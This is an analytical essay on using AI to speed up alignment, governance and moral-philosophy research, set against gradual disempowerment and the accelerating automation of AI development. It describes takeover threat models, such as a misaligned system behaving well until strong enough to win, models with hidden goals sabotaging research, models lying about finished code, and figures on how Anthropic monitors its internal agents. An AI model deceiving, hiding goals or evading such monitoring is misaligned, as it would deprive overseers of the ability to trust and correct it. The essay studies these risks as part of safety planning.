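More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Editors can therefore no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

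Suppose a field used to publish 100 papers a year, 50 of them worth reading, and now publishes 160, with still only 50 worth reading. Output has risen by 60%, but knowledge is growing no faster, and readers have to sort through 110 weak papers instead of 50.

Paper counts also don't show which questions researchers choose. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Most of the AI users relied on older pattern-finding methods rather than language models. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

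To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point p in a space with 768 dimensions, where similar papers lie close together. For a sample of papers with an average position c, they calculated the distance from c to the furthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

The typical extent of topics was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. This difference is modest, and the measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also spread less evenly across topics. Papers that built on the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another. The popularity of a topic and its funding explained almost none of the concentration, but the availability of data seemed to matter a lot.

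Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books and newer, less famous papers. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true, because a biologist can read more widely with AI and still choose a research question that comes with a large dataset.

AI can also draw attention to neglected questions by supplying missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. But laboratories kept determining structures experimentally at almost the same rate, and early-stage drug development hasn't yet turned to the proteins with newly predicted structures.

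These studies are only indirect evidence about research on managing AI. Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI fields out of their estimates of output, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science and the social sciences. Still, if researchers in those fields also move toward topics with plenty of data, new questions, such as how people would live without wages, may get less attention.

### Which research matters most?

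Carlsmith puts alignment first so that safety research keeps up with AI development. Alignment also affects how far people can trust AI's help with other research. A model with hidden goals could sabotage a forecast or a draft treaty as well as a safety study, although people should catch this more easily where they can check the work. Automated alignment research would be useful even if it failed to solve alignment, because evidence of danger could persuade companies and governments to hold back.

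Forethought doesn't rank its three groups of applications, which help people see dangers coming, agree on a response and tackle particular risks. The groups depend on one another. For example, a test for hidden goals may need a treaty to keep companies from skipping it to beat a rival, and the treaty does little good unless the test works. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that more than half might do so later, but it gives no calculation for either figure.

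*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough. Every company's AI could do exactly what its owner wanted while the economy came to depend less and less on people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens. If people responded by asking the government to share out the profits, they would depend on it even more.

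Kulveit and colleagues want much more research on how institutions could keep serving people whose work they no longer need. They call this "ecosystem alignment" and expect it to draw on economics, political science, sociology and anthropology, among other fields. One task is to measure how much influence people still have, which researchers could do by tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make or the complexity of new laws.

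AI could do much of the counting, but interpreting the results would be harder. For example, laws might become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a social system serves people. They recommend better tools for forecasting and bargaining, so their priorities overlap with Forethought's.

### The case for philosophy

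Others give philosophy a high priority because people may soon make moral choices that are hard to reverse. For example, if a society wrongly decided that a certain kind of AI couldn't suffer, it might build billions of copies and an economy that depended on them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's potential value depends on answering several very difficult philosophical questions correctly. A post in Forethought's newsletter argues that philosophically reflective AI systems would be less likely than people to make terrible moral mistakes.

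Bentham's Bulldog personally estimates that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and that there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

One way to get there would be to train evaluators in stages. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems and help developers train better ones. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views.

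A ladder could also pass mistakes up from one generation to the next. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on tools that help people find out what is true, raises the question of how to ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink instead of compounding. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of passing on sound judgement, the chance that all ten did so would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The ladder may also have no single top. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, might reason equally well and still reach different conclusions.

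Under Carl Shulman's plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with known answers, in areas such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performers about ethics. This assumes that the same way of reasoning works in both places, but a system could be excellent at forecasting and still start from the wrong moral intuitions. Bowkis and colleagues question a similar assumption behind training research agents on easier tasks.

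Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why ethics may be harder than other conceptual research. People can't yet check a prediction about AI in 2035, but they can grade older or shorter-term predictions made by the same method. In ethics, people never get that kind of feedback. There may not even be an objectively right way to extend human moral ideas to new cases. If there isn't, people would want AI to extend those ideas the way people would on reflection.

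Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, nonetheless thinks most philosophy can wait. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and these threaten humanity's future only if they send humanity permanently in the wrong direction. He would first build AI systems that don't turn against people, then use them to help with the harder questions. This seems right for any decision that people can postpone or reverse, but commercial pressure could force some decisions early, such as how to treat AI systems that might be conscious.

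He makes an exception for manipulation. An AI that helps with research will constantly influence what people believe, and sometimes they won't be able to tell whether it is informing or manipulating them. Developers need it to understand the difference, and to avoid manipulating people, before they rely on its advice about anything else.

### What would companies do anyway?

Funding a useful application achieves little if a company was about to build it. Forethought expects that outsiders could bring forward the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but some less profitable ones by many months or even years. For example, a tool that produces 1 unit of benefit a month and arrives a year early adds 12 units, more than the roughly 5 units added by a tool that produces 10 units a month but arrives only two weeks early.

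By this test, data analysis needs little extra support, because companies already sell coding agents to anyone who works with data. Investment firms also have good reasons to build forecasting systems, but less reason to study how a law would affect people's political influence in twenty years. A tool for treaty inspections may have no buyers until governments want the treaty.

Companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* describes alignment as a prerequisite for deploying any system, and customers will certainly complain about a model that lies about having finished their code. They are much less likely to notice a hidden goal that affects the model's behaviour only when it has far more power. Companies will therefore probably fund fixes for visible failures, but may spend too little on research into hidden ones. Commercial demand for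 institutional research and moral philosophy is even weaker.

Early work can also lose its value if later AI systems can do it with little effort. This matters less for work that depends on people or takes a long time. An agent in 2030 may be able to reanalyse old datasets in an afternoon, but it won't be able to interview workers as they were in 2026. A long study of workers could therefore be a better use of money now than another analysis of existing records, even though AI speeds up the analysis far more.

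### Research that could backfire

As Leike acknowledged in 2022, an AI system that can do alignment research can probably help with capabilities research too. Forethought accepts that automating one kind of research may speed up others and would count any such effect as a drawback. It thinks negotiation tools have very little effect on the pace of AI, since they might attract some investment but would also draw talented people away from other AI work.

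Carlsmith replies that safety researchers can concentrate on using AI once it becomes available, without trying to make it available sooner. He also argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project adds little. This is a good defence for a small charity or university group, but a weaker one for Anthropic or OpenAI, which can immediately use a better research agent in their own capabilities work.

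A small group could use coordination tools to take power, and Forethought is particularly worried about tools for making commitments. If a group could prove that it would carry out a threat, it could extort concessions from everyone else, and its rivals might rush to do the same. A tool that looks for agreements all sides prefer is harder to abuse, as long as the other sides can still refuse. So which tools people build and who gets to use them matter more than how fast coordination research advances overall.

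### Where speed and importance conflict

AI will probably speed up data analysis the most, but much of that improvement will come without help from people worried about AI. Conceptual alignment and institutional design may matter more, but AI speeds them up less. Empirical alignment has the strongest claim on speedup and importance combined, especially research on hidden failures that customers wouldn't notice. Parts of governance research, such as methods for monitoring chips, also do fairly well on both.

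Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental research first, then use it to speed up other research, makes sense if the other research can wait. The plan is riskier for the questions Kulveit and colleagues raise about how people can keep their influence, because if the answers come too late, people may no longer have enough influence to use them.

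## Will the help arrive before people lose their influence?

Suppose researchers work out how citizens could keep control of their governments after AI has taken over most paid work. People can press politicians to act on the findings if they come while governments still need voters, workers and soldiers. After that, a government can ignore both the researchers and the public.

### Sudden loss

Safety researchers have mostly worried about a takeover by AI. A misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, then act faster than people could respond. A small group of people could also take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) counts this among the main dangers, since whoever controls superintelligence might use it to overpower everyone else.

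Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stage a coup. Replacing them with machines would remove this constraint on the state. Something similar could happen inside companies. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for AI development, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. An executive with a dangerous plan would then have far fewer colleagues to persuade.

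Life might look normal until shortly before a takeover, so researchers couldn't tell from the state of society how much time they had left.

### Gradual loss

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to seize power. They argue that people keep institutions working for them in two ways. People act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people's work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate methods, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

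In the economy, people have influence because they earn wages, and by spending them they largely decide what companies produce. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose both their income and their say over production. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, but AI might do those as well.

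People could lose their influence even if no company wanted that. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. Workers might stop learning skills that they expected AI to have soon, which would make them easier to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

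Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only from person to person. An ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea could spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their texts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

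Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, since an educated workforce pays more tax and a motivated army fights better. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, many more governments could be in the same position. AI surveillance could also help them break up protests before the protests grew large enough to matter.

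Each loss makes the others more likely. A company that replaces its staff can spend part of the savings lobbying against laws that protect jobs and persuading the public that such laws are old-fashioned. Its former employees have less money to campaign with. If the laws then weaken, more companies replace their staff.

People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence, because they could grow richer while controlling less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares in those businesses may not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but still lost power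 to entrepreneurs.

Most of this is theory supported by historical comparisons. Oil states are good evidence that governments listen less to people they don't need, but weaker evidence that people could lose all influence, because those states still employ people as officials, soldiers and police.

### Could people reverse the loss?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies have recovered from terrible governments because those governments still depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A government with AI workers and AI soldiers could survive the same failure, because a general strike would do it little harm and its soldiers would not join a revolt.

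This explains why recovery would be harder than in the past, but it doesn't prove it would be impossible. Much depends on how early people try. When AI does a third of the work, people could still vote to tax or restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can currently intervene, but they warn that a country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens could fall behind others that didn't, leaving the most power with countries whose people had the least influence.

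People might also hope to use one institution to control another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but the regulated institution can influence its regulator too. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Intervention can also leave people dependent on the institution that intervenes. If a government protects its citizens from AI propaganda by deciding what everyone may publish, the citizens must then rely on that government to stay honest.

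A harder objection to answer is that aligned AI would prevent all this. If AI systems did what people wanted, people could ask them to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system isn't enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will also help it cut staff and lobby for looser rules.

Their reply is strong for AI that serves whoever owns it, but less so for AI that helps large numbers of people understand a shared problem and agree on a solution. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in institutions that move too fast for people to follow. Alignment would make such delegates trustworthy, but someone would still have to build them, give them a formal role and make sure ordinary people had them too.

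### A model of the race

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a problem needs 15 years of research at today's pace, and people lose their influence after 3 years. AI already makes the research go 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI, and this speed-up factor doubles every year. For simplicity, the model counts a year of work at today's pace as a year of work without AI. The amount of work done after T years is then:

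work done = 1.2 × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2

Researchers complete 1.7 years' worth of work in the first year, 3.5 in the second and 6.9 in the third. That makes 12.1 years' worth in total, or 81% of what they need. They would finish after 3.3 years, about three months too late.

If they reached the same speed-up factors half a year earlier, they would finish after 2.8 years, in time to use the result. Half a year makes such a difference because more than half of the work happens in the third year, when research is fastest.

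The outcome also depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. If a bottleneck capped it at a factor of 4, researchers would have done only 61% of the work after 3 years. They would finish after 4.5 years, and even if the speed-up started half a year earlier, they would still be more than a year late.

One survey suggests slower growth than the model assumes. The technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. These are guesses about value rather than speed. But if the speed-up factor started at 2 and grew by a quarter each year, researchers would have done 57% of the work after 3 years and would finish it after 4.4 years.

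Putting a finding into practice takes time too. If a parliament needed a year to turn the result into law, researchers would have to finish within 2 years. In the original example, they would have done only 35% of the work by then, so they would need the speed-up about a year and a half earlier.

How useful partial results are depends on the kind of work. If the 15 years of work would produce ten separate safeguards, having eight in time is much better than having none. But a method for inspecting data centres that is 81% finished might not catch anyone.

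### When AI also brings the loss forward

The AI that speeds up the research may also replace people faster. If displacement follows the same curve as research, and people lose their influence after 12.1 years' worth of displacement at today's pace, they still lose it after 3 years. But if both speed up half a year earlier, people lose their influence after 2.6 years, and the research is again only 81% done. Multiplying both speeds by ten would also leave the research 81% done.

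To finish before people lose their influence, research would need a speed-up factor at least 15 ÷ 12.1 = 1.24 times as large as the factor for displacement. If the research factor were only three quarters of the displacement factor, researchers would have done 61% of the work when people lost their influence.

A better research tool might speed up displacement only slightly. Starting the research speed-up half a year earlier lets researchers finish two months before the original deadline, so they finish in time only if the tool brings the deadline forward by less than two months. A tool that checks safety papers would probably meet this condition, because few employers could use it to replace staff. A general agent that companies can use in any office might bring the deadline forward by two months or more.

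### How fast is AI speeding up its own development?

More capable AI models can both help researchers and replace workers, so progress in AI could affect both how soon the help arrives and how soon people lose their influence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

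In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic rated its research and development tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

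The index is a prototype. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A high share of AI-led tasks also doesn't show how much faster the company is working.

The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Together, these figures imply that AI sped up progress to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times its earlier rate. AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period, so its full effect would be somewhat larger.

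Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. METR also thinks the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats their answers as very weak evidence.

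Outsiders can't settle these questions from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is hard to tell by exactly how much.

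Anthropic's earlier public figures were lower. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so anyone who relied on the public figures would have noticed the acceleration late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

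### Does capabilities research go first?

People who expect capabilities research to advance faster than safety research usually point out that capabilities results are easier to measure. An agent trying to raise a coding score learns within hours whether its idea worked. Companies can also sell the improved model, so they have a reason to run more agents on such tasks. New safety questions then come up sooner with each model, but some of them take as long to answer as before.

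MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar pattern across the sciences, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

Anthropic's own figures complicate the claim that safety comes second. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion that AI agents directed. If the two figures cover the same kinds of work, the share of computing power directed by agents was about twice as high in safety work as in other work. So safety researchers at Anthropic seem to be using agents at least as heavily as their colleagues.

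This doesn't mean that safety research is keeping up. The figures cover a single week, and large training runs use a lot of computing power without needing many agents, which would lower the agents' share for capabilities work. The figures also don't measure the quality of the agents' work, and they leave out social and governance research.

### What forecasters expect

Benjamin Todd, whose analysis thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that almost full automation was plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company claims strong progress towards that goal.

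Todd's extrapolation may not hold, because a share that has grown from 1% to 26% can't grow 26-fold again, and the remaining work may include the decisions that are hardest to hand over. The Decoder reports that human code review is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Forecasters have also underestimated how much progress would accelerate. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR found no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would halt progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

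*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how the automation of AI research will develop. An extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance, and just as hard to rule out. Anyone planning safety or governance research therefore faces a wide range of possible dates, and could reasonably prepare for an automated researcher in 2027 without assuming that one will exist by then.

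Forecasts of when people will lose their influence are much rarer. Kulveit and colleagues give no date, but they quote Andrew Critch, who estimated in 2024 a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. This is one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. If it is about right, an automated researcher in 2028 would arrive before the most dangerous period, but perhaps only by a few years.

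### Does anyone measure the loss of influence?

Some existing statistics partly measure how much influence people have. Economists track the share of national income that goes to workers, for example, but AI's earnings currently appear mostly as ordinary company profit. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI's share separately from labour and capital. They also propose tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how much of what people watch and read comes from other people.

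Anthropic's oversight figures are probably the most detailed example from inside one company. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked all of their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system later flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

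That low number could mean that the monitors work well and leave little for people to do, or that people no longer know much about what the agents are doing. To find out which, Anthropic would need someone to examine a random sample of the transcripts that nobody had looked at. A measure for a whole country would have the same problem. For example, a parliament might approve every law an AI drafts because the drafts are excellent or because its members have stopped reading them.

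None of these figures measures how much influence people have lost overall. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which the loss becomes hard to reverse as an open research question. The three years in the timing model are therefore a guess, and improving that estimate would help more than refining the formula.

### Leaving the hard questions to later AI

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many people who expect superintelligence think we only need to align it, then ask it how to share wealth, prevent dictatorship and treat conscious machines. If AI will soon be wiser than any person, it may seem wasteful to spend years on questions that it could answer in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view is partly right, because aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems.

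MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that other problems will arrive first. AI that can do most research might produce new weapons before anyone has a superintelligence they trust. Some solutions also work only if people act in advance. Two countries may agree to share the benefits of AI while neither knows which of them will be ahead. Once one has a clear lead, it has little reason to sign, and wise advice about fairness may not persuade it. Other examples of work that people need to do beforehand are agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions.

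Early decisions can also set precedents. If courts begin to treat AI systems as ordinary property, for example, companies will plan around that rule, and it will be harder to change even if a wiser AI later recommends changing it.

Even with excellent advice, institutions may be unable to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they imagine the century after 1925 compressed in this way. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been much riskier. Advisers could have given the president better options in those 20 minutes, but he would still have had to understand them and persuade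 others.

In 2020 an American advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results, perhaps partly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Using AI to design the vaccine, however quickly, wouldn't have shortened that notice period.

These arguments don't show that people should settle every question now. A rule based on a poor understanding of AI could become hard to undo, and later AI systems may make much of today's analysis unnecessary. Carlsmith's advice to postpone most philosophy is sensible for questions that won't need answers for decades. Research on who will control AI-run armies, or on how citizens without wages could still influence a government, is needed sooner.

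## What could bring the help forward or buy time for it?

People can make AI useful for safety, social and governance research sooner, or they can slow the AI development that the research has to keep up with. In autumn 2026, several AI companies asked governments to help slow development, but by early December they had received very little help.

### Four ways to speed up useful tools

In March 2025 Forethought proposed four methods, beginning with better training material. Developers train models on examples of good work and on scored tasks, and many kinds of research have few of either. Forethought suggests collecting what published papers leave out, such as working notes and conversations between researchers. An alignment laboratory could record each time its scientists considered dropping an idea, why they kept or dropped it, and whether they were right. These records might help correct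 the weakness Kirgis and colleagues found in agents, which dropped promising hypotheses after small tests. Good benchmarks matter just as much, because they give developers a target and let a model learn from many attempts. Forethought thinks a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly.

Developers can also build better software around an existing model. In Zhu and colleagues' economics experiment, fixed programs halved the failure rate without any change to the model. A newer model may make such software unnecessary within months. Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if those months are critical, or if the software produces something that lasts, such as training data.

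A third method is to reserve computing power. As agents do more of the research, a project's speed will depend more on how many chips it gets. A company could promise its alignment team a tenth of the chips that run its research agents, so that the team wouldn't have to compete with product teams for them every week. Forethought wants people to win over company leaders and governments before these decisions come up.

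The remaining method is to remove whatever stops people from using a tool that already works. A foreign ministry might refuse to type its negotiating position into a commercial chatbot because the conversation could leak. A private version on the ministry's own computers would solve that problem, and diplomats who had practised with it would be quicker to use it in a crisis.

Some of this effort would be wasted. To limit the waste, Forethought prefers high-quality datasets to software written for one model, since the data should still be useful when a new model replaces the old one.

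### Can a few months change the order?

Forethought claims that a small gain in time could put a protection in place before the danger arrives. Whether it does depends on how close together the two would otherwise arrive.

If a protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before a danger to 24 months after it, speeding the tool up by three months changes which comes first in only about 6% of cases (3 months out of 48). These are the cases where the tool would otherwise have arrived less than three months late. If the tool could be at most six months early or late, the same speedup would change which comes first in 25% of cases (3 months out of 12).

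Fast AI progress shortens these gaps, which is why Forethought cares about small gains. If everything happened four times as fast, the 48-month range would shrink to 12 months. But people would also have less time to gain their three months. If the gain shrank by the same factor, to about three weeks, the chance would be 6% again. The claim is therefore more convincing for work that people can finish early, such as collecting data, than for work they start after AI progress speeds up.

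### Should 30% of the field do this now?

Forethought's suggestion that around 30% of people in existential risk should already be working on such applications is harder to defend. If 300 out of 1,000 researchers switched to building tools, the remaining 700 would have to become about 1.43 times as productive (1,000 ÷ 700) to keep the field's output the same. That gain would have to be in addition to what they already get from commercial tools, most of which companies would probably have built anyway.

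The estimates improve if civil servants and company staff use the tools too, or if most of the benefit comes later, when AI does a larger share of the work. Forethought argues that many people can build tools at once, whereas people working on policy compete to influence a few important decisions. These are good reasons to move some people, but they don't establish what percentage should move. The field also has few experts who can judge AI-written safety research, and it can't easily spare them.

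### Would the tools speed up AI in general?

The main objection to building these tools is that they may also speed up AI as a whole. Forethought replies that people should build a tool if having it earlier is worth more than the delay in AI progress if nobody built it. That delay might, for example, give a parliament three more months to pass a law.

Some of these tools would help capabilities research more than others. A private advice system for a foreign ministry would hardly help anyone train a stronger model. Records of how alignment scientists choose their next experiment would probably help, because capabilities researchers make similar choices. A company could keep those records from its capabilities teams, but it would give up an advantage.

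Forethought adds that lacking useful applications will do more harm as AI takes on more of the world's important work. That is probably true, but speeding up AI is also likely to do more harm as the systems become more dangerous.

### Will AI companies pay for it?

The best-known test of a promise to reserve computing power is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but the team lasted less than one. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised fifth and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

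Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If the total had grown tenfold by the end of the four years, a fifth of the original amount would have been 2% of the new total. Outsiders also had no way to check how much the team received. A stronger promise would set a share of the company's computing power as it grows and let an outside auditor publish how much the team actually gets.

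A more general reason to doubt that companies will use their best AI for alignment is that most of the thousands of people they already employ don't work on safety. A company that builds human-level AI may well divide the AI's time the same way, because a rival will still be only a few months behind. Company leaders could say that today's systems aren't dangerous enough to justify a change and that they will switch priorities later. Critics reply that a company planning to switch under much greater pressure should show some restraint now.

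But a small share might be enough. If a company always devotes 5% of its research labour to alignment, it gets more alignment research as its agents improve. This could keep pace with capabilities as long as the agents improve at least as fast as alignment gets harder. A shortage of chips may also slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Nobody knows whether 5% would be enough, but a larger share would improve the odds.

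Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November 2026 it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company immediately gives up the work they were doing, so these moves are better evidence of its priorities than a promise about future computing power.

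But much of the new work is on security. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Preventing theft is important, but it doesn't show whether a model has a hidden goal. It isn't clear from Anthropic's staff numbers how many of the people who moved will study that question.

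### Public money

Governments can pay for research that companies neglect. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for independent alignment research, with £15 million. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined its backers and the fund had grown to £27 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than 2,000 times as much, when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* from UA.News. The fund can support researchers whose work has no commercial buyer, but it can't pay for experiments as large as those a big AI company can run.

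Forethought suggests that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, in which they promise to buy a tool if someone builds it. These would suit tools for treaty inspections, which have few other buyers. If a detector for forbidden training runs cost $20 million to develop and had a 40% chance of working, the developer would need a promise of at least $50 million to break even on average. The government would pay nothing if the detector failed.

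The two sides would have to agree beforehand on a test the detector must pass. A government could write such a test for a detector, but not yet for a method of estimating whether a model has hidden goals. Ordinary grants suit that kind of research better.

### Asking everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and an extra year or two to prepare. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

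Agreeing on a slowdown was much easier than carrying one out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump, whose administration didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also disagreed with the call to slow down.

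A private agreement between competitors might also break the law. UA.News reports that it could count as a cartel and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. This is one reason companies need a government to set the rules, even if they all want to slow down.

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies get rules that only they can afford to follow. Large companies can spread the cost of audits over more revenue, but a rule that limits only the most powerful models would mostly affect those same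 companies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts, including independent audits and evaluators who work inside each company. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Taking an extra year or two would therefore use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or because export controls kept it short of chips.

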